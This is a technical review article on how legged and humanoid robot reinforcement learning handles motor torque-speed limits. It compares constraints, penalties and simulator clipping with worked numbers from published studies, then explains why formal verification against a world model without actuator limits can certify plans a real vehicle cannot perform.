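The torque budget is 0.025, but on a robot with twelve joints, each joint over its limit adds only one twelfth to the cost. The budget therefore allows an average of 0.3 joints over the limit per step, so one knee could exceed its limit 30 percent of the time without breaking the constraint. The trained policies stayed far below that. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking on Raibo, KAIST's own four-legged robot, the measured torque cost was 0.002, equal to one joint over its limit on 2.4 percent of steps.

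The team also compared reward tuning with constraints, starting from a robot that scraped its body on the ground, slipped and walked with the wrong gait. Reward tuning took nine rounds, with weights from 1 to 10,000. A slip weight of 10,000 cut the velocity reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they reduced it to 1,000. With constraints, they fixed one fault per round and finished in three. The comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, because the team planned both sequences themselves and a practised engineer would probably not start a weight at 1 and need 10,000.

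A transfer test between two robots is better evidence for constraints. A twelve-term reward and the method with constraints were both tuned on Raibo, then used to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The settings stayed the same, except that the torque weight scaled automatically with mass. The policy trained with the twelve-term reward followed commands poorly and held its hips far from the intended posture, while the policy trained with constraints walked about as well as Raibo did.

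### Constraints as Terminations, step by step

Methods like Kim's train an extra network output for every constraint to predict its future cost. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) removes these outputs with a method called Constraints as Terminations, in which a policy that violates a limit loses a share of all its future reward. The robot is Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 N·m.

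Suppose a knee applies 3.6 N·m late in training:

1. The algorithm measures the violation, 3.6 − 3 = 0.6 N·m. Below the limit, the violation counts as zero.
2. It divides this by a running average of the worst violation in recent batches of training data. If that is 1.2 N·m, the result is 0.5. Anything above 1 counts as 1.
3. It multiplies by a ceiling, which is 0.25 for torque at the end of training. This gives 0.125.
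4. It does the same for every other constraint, more than 60 in all, and keeps the largest result, δ.
5. It multiplies the reward at this step, and every later reward, by 1 − δ.

δ acts as the probability that the reward stream ends at this step, which gives the method its name. If the robot earns one point per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward is 100 points, and a single violation with δ = 0.125 removes 12.5 of them. Ten such steps in a row would leave about 26 percent of the future reward. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so the policy can learn to recover.

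The reward lost to a violation grows with the future reward the policy can expect, whereas a fixed penalty becomes relatively weaker as the task reward grows. The loss for a violation of a given size also grows as the policy improves. Once the worst recent violation has fallen to 0.6 N·m, a violation of that size removes the full 25 percent of expected future reward. The method needs rewards that are zero or positive, because the policy would benefit from losing negative ones.

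Chane-Sane and colleagues call a constraint "hard" if its ceiling is 1, so that a violation as bad as the worst on record forfeits all reward from then on. They apply hard constraints only to collisions and excessive foot forces. Torque is a soft constraint, whose ceiling rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the policy can explore before the punishment gets severe.

In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded 3 N·m on some joint 0.5 percent of the time. The gradual approach was essential. When the team ended the reward stream on every violation, or set all the ceilings to 1, the robot learned nothing and scored zero. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

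Their other baseline, N-P3O, penalizes expected cost above a budget with a fixed weight. It exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time and scored 593 points against 683. The team built this baseline themselves, and it converged only after they turned two of the constraints back into rewards. Kim and colleagues also tried a version of P3O on Raibo and measured a torque cost that rounded to zero. The 8 percent violation rate probably depends as much on the robot and the settings as on the algorithm.

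On the real Solo-12, the team tested two versions over an obstacle course. One rewards the robot for following the commanded velocity, and the other makes this task a constraint, so straying from the command also reduces future reward. Each single-obstacle success rate comes from 40 attempts.

| Obstacle | Task as reward: success | Task as reward: time over 3 N·m | Task as constraint: success | Task as constraint: time over 3 N·m |
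|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, head-on | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85.0% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95.0% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85.0% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The version with the task as a reward would often not take the stairs sideways. The other version usually did, but it exceeded the torque limit about three times as often overall. Setting the limit in physical units only determined where most of the trade-offs between performance and violation fell, and did not remove them.

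### Where the methods stand in 2026

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo et al., 2024), from the Toulouse group that developed Constraints as Terminations, moved on to harder obstacles, training Solo-12 to climb a 40 cm step, one and a half times the robot's height, using a depth camera. In simulation, torque violations at the joints examined stayed under 4 percent on most levels. Policies trained the same way without constraints got further along the course but committed far more violations, and the team judged them unfit for the real robot.

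The same group's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) constrains torque, joint speed and joint acceleration on Bolt, a small two-legged robot. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies constraints at each instant to a simulated walking problem that earlier work handled with penalties for effort and overstrained joints. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) imposes constraints through a separate optimisation, so that engineers can use different limits in training and on the robot.

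*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison with penalties. It trains Unitree's Go2 to cross rough ground, using Constraints as Terminations for operating limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and body tilt, and then trains other versions that handle those limits differently. Its violation rate is the share of steps over the limit for the worst combination of limit and joint, so it isn't comparable with the Solo-12 figures.

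| How the limits enter training | Violation rate | Cost of transport on flat ground |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints, with an energy penalty | 0.50% | 0.28 |
| Penalties on the excess, with an energy penalty | 1.9% | 0.34 |
| Conventional many-term reward | 13.3% | 0.64 |
| No limits, with an energy penalty | 53.4% | 1.53 |

Without actuator limits, the policy exploited the simulator and operated outside the real robot's range half the time, even though the reward penalized energy use, so an energy penalty alone is not a substitute for a limit.

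The gap between constraints and penalties is much smaller. These penalties have a corner at the limit, and they cut violations to a seventh of the conventional reward's rate. Kordos and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot. They conclude that simple penalties are not sufficient. But they used the same weight for every limit, regardless of units, and three widely spaced values are a small search. Separate weights might well have closed more of the gap, though they would have required the tuning that constraints are supposed to avoid.

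Researchers disagree about whether energy belongs among the constraints. Kordos and colleagues keep it as a penalty because it expresses a preference among feasible motions. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four constrained algorithms and chose one that uses a multiplier to enforce an energy budget on the child-sized humanoid BRUCE. They report about 2.3 times less energy use than with energy terms in the reward. Datasheets don't specify an energy budget, so they still had to search for one step by step. The budget has a physical meaning, which makes it easier to reason about than a reward weight.

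For robots with many constraints, Constraints as Terminations now looks like the simpler option. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (October 2026) notes that multiplier methods and others that predict each constraint's cost separately become more complicated and less stable as constraints are added, while stochastic termination works with ordinary training code. Kim and colleagues had already reduced that complexity by predicting all the costs with one shared network, which needed a tenth as many parameters as separate networks.

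### Rare violations and generous physics

Solo-12's policy runs 50 times a second, so a violation rate of 0.5 percent averages out to one step every four seconds. On the real robot, violations were about 14 times as frequent on the platform as on the stairs taken head-on, because a policy uses its budget where extra torque helps most. A budget of zero is hard to reach in training because the random noise in the policy's commands will sometimes cross any limit, so Kim and colleagues settled for a small positive budget. With the previous section's noise of 5 N·m, even a 2.5 percent budget pushes the average command down to about 30 N·m on a joint with a limit of 40 N·m.

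How much a rare violation matters depends on the kind of limit. Solo-12's motors can exceed their 3 N·m limit, and did so in the hardware tests. That limit protects the motors, and an occasional brief excess probably does little harm. But a real motor can't exceed the sloping part of the torque-speed line at all, so if the simulated motor does, the robot will produce less torque than the simulation did.

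The published constraints mostly don't describe that slope either. Kim's team and the Toulouse group cap torque and speed separately, so the joint from the worked example could apply 40 N·m at 42 rad/s without violating either cap. An engineer can write a constraint that depends on speed, but has to think of it first. The *SoloParkour* team did not anticipate the battery's current limit, so they left it out of both the simulator and the constraints. Their policy respected the motor limits but likely hit the battery's, and the team thinks the batteries were damaged.

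Some researchers who use stochastic termination already treat torque separately. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) notes that a simulator can enforce maximum torque directly, and uses termination only for quantities the simulator can't cap, such as the force of the ground on the feet.

If the simulator doesn't enforce the torque limit, the simulated joint delivers the excess torque, and the policy can learn to depend on it. With a ceiling of 0.25, one violating step removes at most a quarter of the future reward, while a fall may remove all of it. If the robot is about to fall while a joint is moving at 42 rad/s, the policy gets a higher training score by commanding 40 N·m and accepting the loss. The simulated joint delivers the 40 N·m and the robot stays up, but the real joint delivers only 20 N·m.

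## The case for limits in the simulator's dynamics

A simulator that applied the motor's real limit would have delivered only 20 N·m in that stumble. The simulated robot would have fallen, as the real one does, and the policy would have had to learn another way to stay up, such as stepping earlier. A policy can't come to depend on torque it never receives in training, and this is the basic argument for writing the torque-speed limit into the dynamics. The engineer also doesn't have to choose a penalty weight or a violation budget for the limit.

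When the simulator limits torque, an excessive command produces less torque than requested, as it would on a real motor. The policy therefore trains under roughly the same conditions as on the robot, and the reward doesn't need a penalty for requesting too much torque.

### Clipping, step by step

Clipping happens between the position controller, which turns the policy's target angle into a torque, and the physics engine. Shin and colleagues used the steps below for KAIST Hound. The numbers are for the worked joint, which is turning at 42 rad/s and has a target 1.64 rad ahead of its current angle.

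1. The position controller multiplies the angle error by a stiffness and subtracts the joint speed times a damping gain. With Hound's gains of 50 N·m/rad and 1 N·m·s/rad, the desired torque is 50·1.64 − 1·42 = 40 N·m.
2. The simulator converts this to the motor's side of the gearbox. With a 10:1 ratio, the motor has to produce 4 N·m at 420 rad/s.
3. The simulator compares that point with the operating region. The torque is within the 4 N·m peak but above the sloping voltage line, so the simulator lowers it to the 2 N·m that the line allows at this speed.
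4. It converts the clipped torque back to the joint, which gives 20 N·m.
5. The physics engine applies the 20 N·m and computes the joint's next angle and speed.

On the real Hound, the motor drives take current commands instead of torque commands. Shin and colleagues measured torque against current on single motors and fitted a curve, so the software can command the extra current needed when the iron core saturates.

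The simulator must repeat the calculation at every physics step, because the available torque falls as the joint speeds up. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the policy issues 50 commands a second and the simulated joint controller computes torques 200 times a second. The table shows the joint from the worked example, with its 0.1 kg·m² link, during one such 20-millisecond command, with the desired torque constant at 40 N·m.

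| Time (ms) | Speed with clipping (rad/s) | Torque available at that speed (N·m) | Speed with a fixed 40 N·m cap (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 20.0 | 42 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 16.7 | 44 |
| 10 | 43.8 | 13.9 | 46 |
| 15 | 44.5 | 11.6 | 48 |
| 20 | 45.1 | 9.6 | 50 |

After a single command, the joint with the fixed cap is turning at 50 rad/s, faster than the real motor could ever drive it.

Converting to the motor's side takes more care when joints share hardware. Hound's hip and knee motors form one unit, and the knee motor's speed is the knee's gear ratio times the knee speed, plus the hip speed. If the worked joint were a knee built this way, turning at 42 rad/s while the hip turned at 20 rad/s in the same direction, the knee motor would spin at 440 rad/s instead of 420, and the torque available at the knee would fall from 20 to about 13 N·m. A simulator that used only the knee's speed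 to set the limit would still allow 20 N·m.

### What clipping changes for the optimiser

An earlier example gave each N·m of torque a task reward of b points and subtracted an energy penalty of 0.05·u². The best torque then depended on the task, and it exceeded the motor's limit whenever b was above 4. Clipping changes the result:

| Gain per N·m, b | Penalty alone | Penalty with clipping, low speed | Penalty with clipping, 42 rad/s |
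|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 N·m | 10 N·m | 10 N·m |
| 4 | 40 N·m | 40 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 8 | 80 N·m | 40 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 12 | 120 N·m | 40 N·m | 20 N·m |

With the limit in the simulator, the penalty still saves energy on the easy task, and the motor runs at its limit on the hard ones. The predicted score is also right. With b = 8 at low speed, 40 N·m scores 240 points both in the simulator and on the real joint. Without the limit, the simulator predicted 320 points for a torque the motor couldn't produce. The engineer can now set the penalty weight based only on the value of battery charge, since lowering the weight no longer makes the simulated motor stronger.

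### Why two numbers per joint make a rectangle

The torque and speed limits in a URDF file form a rectangle because the simulator checks each one separately. A real motor's operating region has a sloping edge because torque and speed draw on the same supply voltage. A single inequality therefore limits them together, and no pair of constants can reproduce it.

A rectangular limit of 40 N·m by 48 rad/s is least accurate at maximum torque and speed, where the error also does the most harm. There it allows the example joint 1,920 W of mechanical power, a third more than the 1,440 W the motor can reach.

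A smaller rectangle of torque and speed limits keeps the policy from learning to use impossible torque, but also keeps it from using the weaker torque available at higher speeds. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors and entered only the corner of each curve in the simulator. The knee, for instance, got limits of 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s. The T1 walked and ran at up to 2 m/s with these limits, but the paper doesn't test their effect separately from the rest of the method.

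Simulators no longer restrict this choice. The PhysX physics engine can apply NVIDIA's sloping envelope directly. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, includes actuator models, which calculate each joint's torque before the engine applies it, so a team can program in any limit it can describe. The main difficulty is getting the motor data.

### KAIST Hound on the treadmill

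The clearest test comes from KAIST Hound, for which Shin and colleagues trained one policy with clipping to the operating region and one without. Both policies had the same reward, which gave up to 6 points for following the commanded velocity and penalized torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt commands. The experiment therefore compares penalties alone with penalties plus clipping. Both policies ran at 6.5 m/s in simulation.

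The team then took the policy trained without clipping and ran it in a simulator with clipping. Nothing changed at speeds below 3 m/s, because the policy's torques were already inside the operating region. From 4 m/s, its average reward fell, and the drop grew with speed.

On a real treadmill, they raised the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counted each speed as a success if the robot held it for 10 seconds. They also tested their other changes for high-speed running, a reward for a symmetrical gait and a lighter foot that cut the lower leg's rotational inertia to 37 percent of its original value.

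| Controller | Best treadmill speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 6.5 |
| Without the reward for a symmetrical gait | 6.0 |
| With the original, heavier foot | 5.5 |
| Without clipping in training | 4.5 |

The policy trained without clipping fell at 5 m/s. The complete method failed only at 7 m/s, when the belt carried the robot backwards until its feet left the treadmill. Removing clipping therefore lowered the failure speed by 2 m/s, twice as much as going back to the heavier foot. In the simulator with clipping, the policy trained without it had already begun to have trouble at 4 m/s, so the team could have predicted the fall without risking the robot.

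The team also measured how much reward each policy lost between simulation and the treadmill. The loss stopped growing at about 3.5 m/s for the policy trained with clipping, but kept growing for the other policy until the robot fell. This measure is a little indirect because a neural network estimated the robot's speed and the team left out the reward terms that depend on foot contact, which are noisy at high speed. The falls and treadmill speeds don't depend on this measure.

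In recordings of one leg at 6.5 m/s, the knee motor brakes early in each step, and its torque follows the sloping edge of the operating region, both in simulation and on the robot. The torque limit is higher for braking than for driving, and a model with a single limit for both would have ruled out these torques. Outdoors, the same policy ran 100 m in 19.87 seconds and finished all nine attempts without a fall.

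This is strong evidence for one robot, but the table gives one best speed for each version, and retraining the same version can produce a somewhat better or worse policy. The team also didn't search for penalty weights that would suit the version without clipping. A heavier torque penalty might have kept that version inside the operating region.

A heavier penalty would probably have made the robot slower, though. At high speeds, the torque and joint-speed penalties were already large enough that the robot tended to stop following the command, and the team had to raise the tracking reward during training to prevent this. Shin and colleagues left a comparison with constrained learning for future work.

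### Excess commands that cost nothing

As an earlier example showed, a penalty on the clipped torque is the same for every excessive command. Shin and colleagues' torque penalty has this weakness, and they found that their penalty on abrupt commands discourages excessive commands instead.

In the worked example, suppose the joint is moving at 42 rad/s and its previous target was 1 rad ahead of its current angle. A new target 1.24 rad ahead requires 20 N·m, the most the motor can deliver at that speed. A target 1.64 rad ahead requires 40 N·m, which the simulator clips to 20. Both targets therefore produce the same motion, and with Hound's weights both incur a torque penalty of 0.08 points. But the penalty on the squared change in target is 0.14 points for the first and 1.02 for the second, so training favours the first, which stays inside the operating region.

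The training data are consistent with this explanation. In every training round, 400 simulated robots produced 160,000 torque commands. The share outside the operating region was close to zero at low commanded speeds and rose as those speeds increased. Across four repeated training runs, it settled at a lower level with clipping than without. Clipping therefore also reduced how often the policy commanded impossible torques, although neither policy had been directly trained to avoid them.

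This works only with the smoothness penalty. When the team trained a policy without it, the policy vibrated on the real robot. The paper gives no measurements of the vibration, but the result fits the earlier example of a joint that shakes within its torque limit. Penalizing the desired torque instead of the clipped torque would also distinguish the two targets above, with penalties of 0.08 and 0.32 points.

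### Fitting the limit to Spot

Hound's operating region came from motor specifications. For a robot without such data, the limit can be worked out from how the robot moves. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Spot's knees in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*. Each knee motor works through a lead screw, so the torque it can deliver depends on the joint's angle as well as its speed. Boston Dynamics' documentation gave the limit at each angle, but the limit at each speed and the friction in the joints were unknown.

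Their first policies had produced less torque on the robot than expected, swung the legs forward too slowly and overshot the target angles. They then improved the simulator in five steps:

1. They ran a policy on the real robot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and recorded the joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs. One sequence was running at 4 m/s, and the others mixed directions, random commands and a human driver.
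2. They ran the same policy through the same commands in simulation, with trial values for eight numbers. Two described friction, and six described the knee's torque-speed limit.
3. They scored how far the simulated data were from the real data.
4. An evolutionary search method, CMA-ES, proposed new values near the ones that had scored best. It tried 10 sets of values in each of 100 rounds.
5. They trained a new policy in the simulator with the best values.

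The score compares whole collections of data, regardless of the order of events. One of its two parts, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the points of one collection would have to move to match the other. Comparing the runs moment by moment would be hard because small errors accumulate over a run, and because the team couldn't start the simulator in exactly the real robot's state. For example, Spot's onboard sensors can't directly measure the height of its body.

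The search started from a knee torque limit of 70 N·m at standstill, falling to zero at 20 rad/s. It ended with limits of about 97 N·m in one direction and 109 N·m in the other, constant up to 8 or 9 rad/s, and top speeds of 25 and 22 rad/s. The fitted region is larger than the starting guess in every direction, so fitting a limit can give a policy more torque than a cautious guess would allow.

With the new simulator, Spot's highest sustained speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s. Another passage gives 3.8 m/s for the earlier policy. Boston Dynamics' standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s. The new policy also ran with all four feet off the ground for part of each stride, which earlier policies had failed to do on the robot.

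Miller and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the torque-speed limit, because they also changed friction and made small changes to the reward weights. The search can also fail to separate friction from the torque-speed limit, since more friction and less available torque both make a leg swing more slowly. A wrong pair of values could score well if the errors cancel.

The policy that recorded the data never reached 4 m/s, so the new policy, at 5.2 m/s, was running outside the range of the data used for the fit. It still worked, even though the simulator left out the power limit that Spot's motors share. The study is good evidence that fitting a simulated actuator to the real one can make a robot much faster, but it is weaker evidence about clipping alone than the Hound experiment is.

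### A torque envelope and a braking penalty

Humanoids doing flips put even more load on their motors. The *OmniXtreme* team trained one policy for Unitree's G1 to perform 24 flips, handsprings, breakdance moves and other acrobatics on the real robot. The policy first learned to copy specialist policies, one for each motion. The team then froze it and used a simulator with a torque-speed envelope to train a smaller network that corrects its commands.

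The envelope uses four numbers for each type of motor. For the G1's knee, the limit is 111 N·m when driving and 131 N·m when braking. Both limits are constant up to 14.5 rad/s, then fall linearly to zero at 22.7 rad/s. The simulator clips the torque to this envelope and then subtracts friction, which at the knee is 2.4 N·m plus 0.24 N·m for each rad/s. At 18.6 rad/s, halfway down the slope, the driving limit is 55.5 N·m, and the motor delivers about 49 N·m after friction. A fixed cap of 111 N·m would let the simulated knee deliver more than twice that.

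The braking side of this envelope is only approximate, because it falls to zero at the same speed as the driving side.

The team found that the envelope was not enough for hard landings. When the knees absorb an impact, the power flowing back from the motors can trigger the robot's overcurrent protection. The team therefore added a penalty to the reward for each knee that brakes with more than 150 W:

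10·((braking power − 150)/500)²

The penalty subtracts 0.9 points per step at 300 W and 10 at 650 W. The rewards for copying the motion add up to at most 5 points per step, so the penalty for a knee braking at 650 W is twice the reward for perfect tracking. The envelope alone would let the knee brake at 131 N·m and 14.5 rad/s, which is 1,900 W, where the penalty is more than 120 points. In practice, the penalty acts as a limit that the simulator doesn't contain.

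The team added the parts one at a time and tried each version on the robot:

| Skill | Original policy | Corrections trained with the envelope | Plus stronger randomisation | Plus braking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdance | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Failed, mainly on power protection | Stable |

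Randomisation here means varying the simulated physics, pushes and starting poses during training so that the policy can handle unexpected conditions. The paper concludes that the envelope is enough to stabilise flips. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the original policy had no correction network. The second version adds both the extra training and the envelope, so corrections trained without the envelope might also have stabilised the flips. The table also gives verdicts but no success rates.

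The evidence for the braking penalty is better because the last two versions differ only in that penalty, and most of the failures it removed were of the kind it was meant to prevent. The full method succeeded in 91 percent of 157 attempts on the robot, with rates ranging from 80 percent for acrobatics to 96 percent for flips.

### How common the practice is

Some kind of hard torque limit is already normal in humanoid training. *OmniXtreme* reports that earlier humanoid projects modelled actuators mainly with joint position limits and simple torque caps. More recent work makes the cap depend on speed. The bicycle robot's team does this too, and measured the motors' torque constants on a test rig. The robot needs an accurate limit because getting up from lying upside down takes about 4,600 W and 130 A.

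None of these teams relies on clipping alone:

| Robot and source | Torque limit in the simulator | Effort that the reward also penalises |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST Hound, Shin and colleagues | Sloping, with more torque for braking | Torque, joint speed |
| Spot, Miller and colleagues | Sloping at the knees, flat at the hips | Torque, joint speed |
| Unitree G1, *OmniXtreme* | Sloping, with more torque for braking | Knee braking power |
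| Booster T1, Chen and colleagues | Rectangle at the corner of the measured curve | Torque, energy, joint speed |
| Bicycle robot, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* | Computed from current, voltage and torque constant | Extreme torque, and power in some tasks |

All five teams also penalise abrupt commands, which fits what Shin and colleagues found about vibration. In addition, the bicycle team ends a training run when a motor exceeds its torque, speed or power rating.

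### When tight limits block learning

If the real motors are barely strong enough for a jump, the random noise in an untrained policy's commands may never produce one, and the policy may learn to stand still instead. With stronger motors, even a clumsy attempt gets the robot off the ground and gives training a jump to improve. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists torque limits among eight features of a training environment that can strongly affect whether learning succeeds.

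A common answer is to start training with generous limits and tighten them gradually. For the worked motor, an engineer might multiply the supply voltage and the peak torque by a factor that falls from 1.5 to 1 during training. At low speed, the joint's torque limit then falls steadily from 60 to 40 N·m. At 42 rad/s, it falls from 60 to about 47 N·m over the first two thirds of the schedule, then to 20 N·m in the last third. At high speed, the policy therefore has to adapt most just before the schedule ends, so training should continue for some time at the final limits.

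Stopping too early would leave a policy that has only practised with stronger motors. Reda and colleagues showed how much a similar mismatch between training and testing can hurt performance by varying a simulated walker's starting pose. A policy trained from nearly identical poses scored 2,459 from those poses, but only 10 when it started from joint angles anywhere in the walker's range. A policy trained on the full range scored 585 on that harder test.

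Several of the teams above made learning easier at first without loosening the clipping limit:

- Shin and colleagues left Hound's motors alone and raised the commanded speed. Training began with commands of at most 1.5 m/s and ended with commands up to 7 m/s, so the limit hardly mattered until the robot could already run.
- The *OmniXtreme* team taught the G1 its motions first and added the envelope afterwards.
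- The bicycle team switched on its rules for ending a run, including the ones for motor ratings, only after a number of training rounds.

These projects show that learning a skill before the full limit applies can help. They don't test gradual tightening of the clipping limit itself, so the evidence for that method is indirect.

Gradually tightening the limit can also fail when the real limit requires a completely different motion. Suppose a motor with a 40 N·m limit has to raise a heavy arm from hanging down to pointing straight up, and holding the arm horizontal takes 70 N·m. If training starts with a limit of 80 N·m, the policy learns to lift the arm directly. Once the limit falls below about 51 N·m, a single push from rest can no longer get the arm to the top, and the policy has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Learning to lift the arm doesn't help the policy discover this,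 so it faces the same exploration problem that the loose limit was supposed to solve.

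## Why a check against an unlimited model can pass an impossible plan

A hardware test will usually reveal that a simulated motor is too strong, as the treadmill test did when KAIST Hound fell at 5 m/s. Some teams also want a proof, so they give the plan or policy to a verifier. If the world model has no actuator limit, every step of the proof can be correct even if the machine can't perform the motion. Changing the penalty weights in the reward doesn't fix this, because they don't affect which plans the verifier passes.

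### What goes into a proof

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the parts of a guarantee as mathematical functions. A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. A specification ψ gives a policy π in a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a vehicle never hits anything. The verifier computes or estimates that value, ψ(π, m).

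The reward appears nowhere in ψ(π, m). A penalty with weight λ influences which plan the optimiser produces, but the verifier then does the same calculation on that plan whatever λ was. The argument has four steps:

1. The world model and the specification together fix the set of plans that pass.
2. The weight λ changes which plan the optimiser proposes.
3. A new λ can therefore swap a failing plan for a passing one, or one passing plan for another, but the set of passing plans stays the same.
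4. If the machine can't perform any plan in that set, then for every λ the proposed plan either fails the check or passes it and fails on the machine.

The last step holds only if the set contains no plans the machine can perform. If it contains some, a well-chosen penalty weight may lead to one of them. The verifier returns "verified" in both cases, so its result doesn't distinguish them.

### A vehicle four metres from a wall

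Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 4 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The world model carries out any braking command exactly. The specification requires the vehicle to stop without hitting the wall.

Braking reduces v²/2 by the deceleration times the distance covered. At 10 m/s, v²/2 is 50, so stopping within 4 m takes an average deceleration over that distance of at least 12.5 m/s². The peak can't be lower than the average, so every plan that passes requires, at some point, at least two and a half times the deceleration the brakes can deliver.

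Different penalties pick different plans from this set:

| Penalty | Best plan that stops within 4 m | Peak braking (m/s²) | Real speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the peak | Constant braking for 0.8 s | 12.5 | 7.75 |
| On squared braking, added up over time | Starts hard and eases off evenly to zero over 1.2 s | 16.7 | 7.75 |
| On braking above 5 m/s² only, added up over time | Sheds 3.7 m/s almost instantly, then brakes at 5 m/s² for about 1.3 s | No upper bound | 7.75 |

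The squared penalty is the standard way to discourage effort, but here it produces a higher peak than constant braking. Its plan has a total squared effort of 111, against 125 for constant braking. Removing speed early shortens the rest of the journey, so the optimiser brakes hardest at the start and less later. The penalty on braking above 5 m/s² produces an even higher peak. This penalty is the same for each m/s of speed removed by excess braking, however abruptly the vehicle brakes, so the optimiser removes that speed all at once.

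The three plans have the same result on the real vehicle. Each specifies braking of at least 5 m/s² until the vehicle reaches the wall, so the brakes deliver 5 m/s² throughout. After 4 m, v² has fallen from 100 to 60 m²/s², and the vehicle hits the wall at 7.75 m/s with 60 percent of its kinetic energy left.

Changing the penalty weight doesn't help. Suppose a crash subtracts 1,000 points and the squared penalty has weight λ. For any λ below 9, the optimiser chooses the plan that peaks at 16.7 m/s². Above 9, the penalty for stopping exceeds the 1,000 points for crashing, so the optimiser doesn't brake at all, and the verifier rejects that plan. A cap in the model that is too loose, such as 15 m/s², removes some impossible plans but still allows constant braking at 12.5 m/s².

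If the transition rule caps every command at 5 m/s², the verifier returns "falsified" for all three plans. More usefully, it can also compute how far from the wall the vehicle has to be, which is v²/(2·5), or 10 m.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a robot stays clear of moving obstacles. The safe distance has to include the robot's braking distance, v²/(2b), where b is its braking rate, plus the distance an obstacle can cover at its top speed V while the robot stops, V·v/b. If an obstacle approaches at 1 m/s, the example vehicle, moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², needs 10 m plus 2 m. Entering 12.5 m/s² for b reduces the total to 4.8 m, and the algebra is still valid. But the theorem only covers a robot that brakes at rate b, so someone still has to check that the real robot can.

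### Extra commands can make a proof stronger or worthless

A model that allows too much is sometimes a cautious model. Whether it is depends on the claim:

- For a proof that no command can cause harm, the verifier has to check every command. Extra commands give it more to check, so a proof that survives them also holds for the real machine.
- For a proof that some command prevents harm, the verifier needs only one command that works. Extra commands give it more candidates, and the one it finds may be one the machine can't carry out.

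The braking plans are examples of the second claim, where the plan is the command that is supposed to work. Control barrier functions, which certify a region that a system can always stay inside, also rely on the claim that a suitable command exists.

A proof that no command causes harm is still sound in an unlimited model, but it usually becomes impossible to get. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s toward a person 50 m ahead, and the specification is that it can't reach the person within one second, whatever the controller does. If the vehicle can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², it covers at most 12.5 m and the specification holds. In an unlimited model it can accelerate at 80 m/s² and cover the full 50 m, so the verifier returns "falsified", with an impossible trajectory as the counterexample. Such false alarms don't let unsafe designs pass, but an engineer who gets many of them might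 reasonably stop trusting the tool.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for self-driving cars from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), contains both claims in a single formula. It gives the smallest safe gap behind another car in the same lane:

gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b and b_f are their braking rates, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its highest acceleration. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rule's logical foundations, defines b_f as the front car's maximum emergency braking, but b as only the maximum comfortable braking of the rear car, which has to avoid the collision. The rule also assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds.

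With both cars at 10 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, and a highest acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap changes like this:

| Model of the two cars | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 8 | 11.1 |
| Front car's brakes overstated | 5 | 10 | 12.35 |
| Rear car's brakes overstated | 10 | 8 | 5.05 |

Overstating the front car's braking adds just over a metre of unnecessary gap, while overstating the rear car's braking cuts the gap to less than half of what that car needs. Even for a single car, the safe direction of error depends on the limit, since overstating the rear car's acceleration makes the gap longer. Neither generous nor strict limits are therefore a good rule on their own.

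Robust control problems combine the two claims, because a controller has to reach its target whatever the wind or road conditions. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (Goubault and Putot, 2023) describes the classical version as the existence of a controller that reaches a target for every disturbance in a given set. Making the set of disturbances too large is safe, but making the set of commands too large can let an impossible plan pass the check.

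The two claims also call for different calculations. To prove that the system avoids something, a tool can compute an outer approximation, a set of states that is too large. To prove that some command succeeds, it often needs an inner approximation, a set that is too small, so that every state in it works. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) computes such sets for a simple car model with an adversarial disturbance and notes that inner approximations are usually harder to compute. This may partly explain why so much advice on caution covers only making sets larger.

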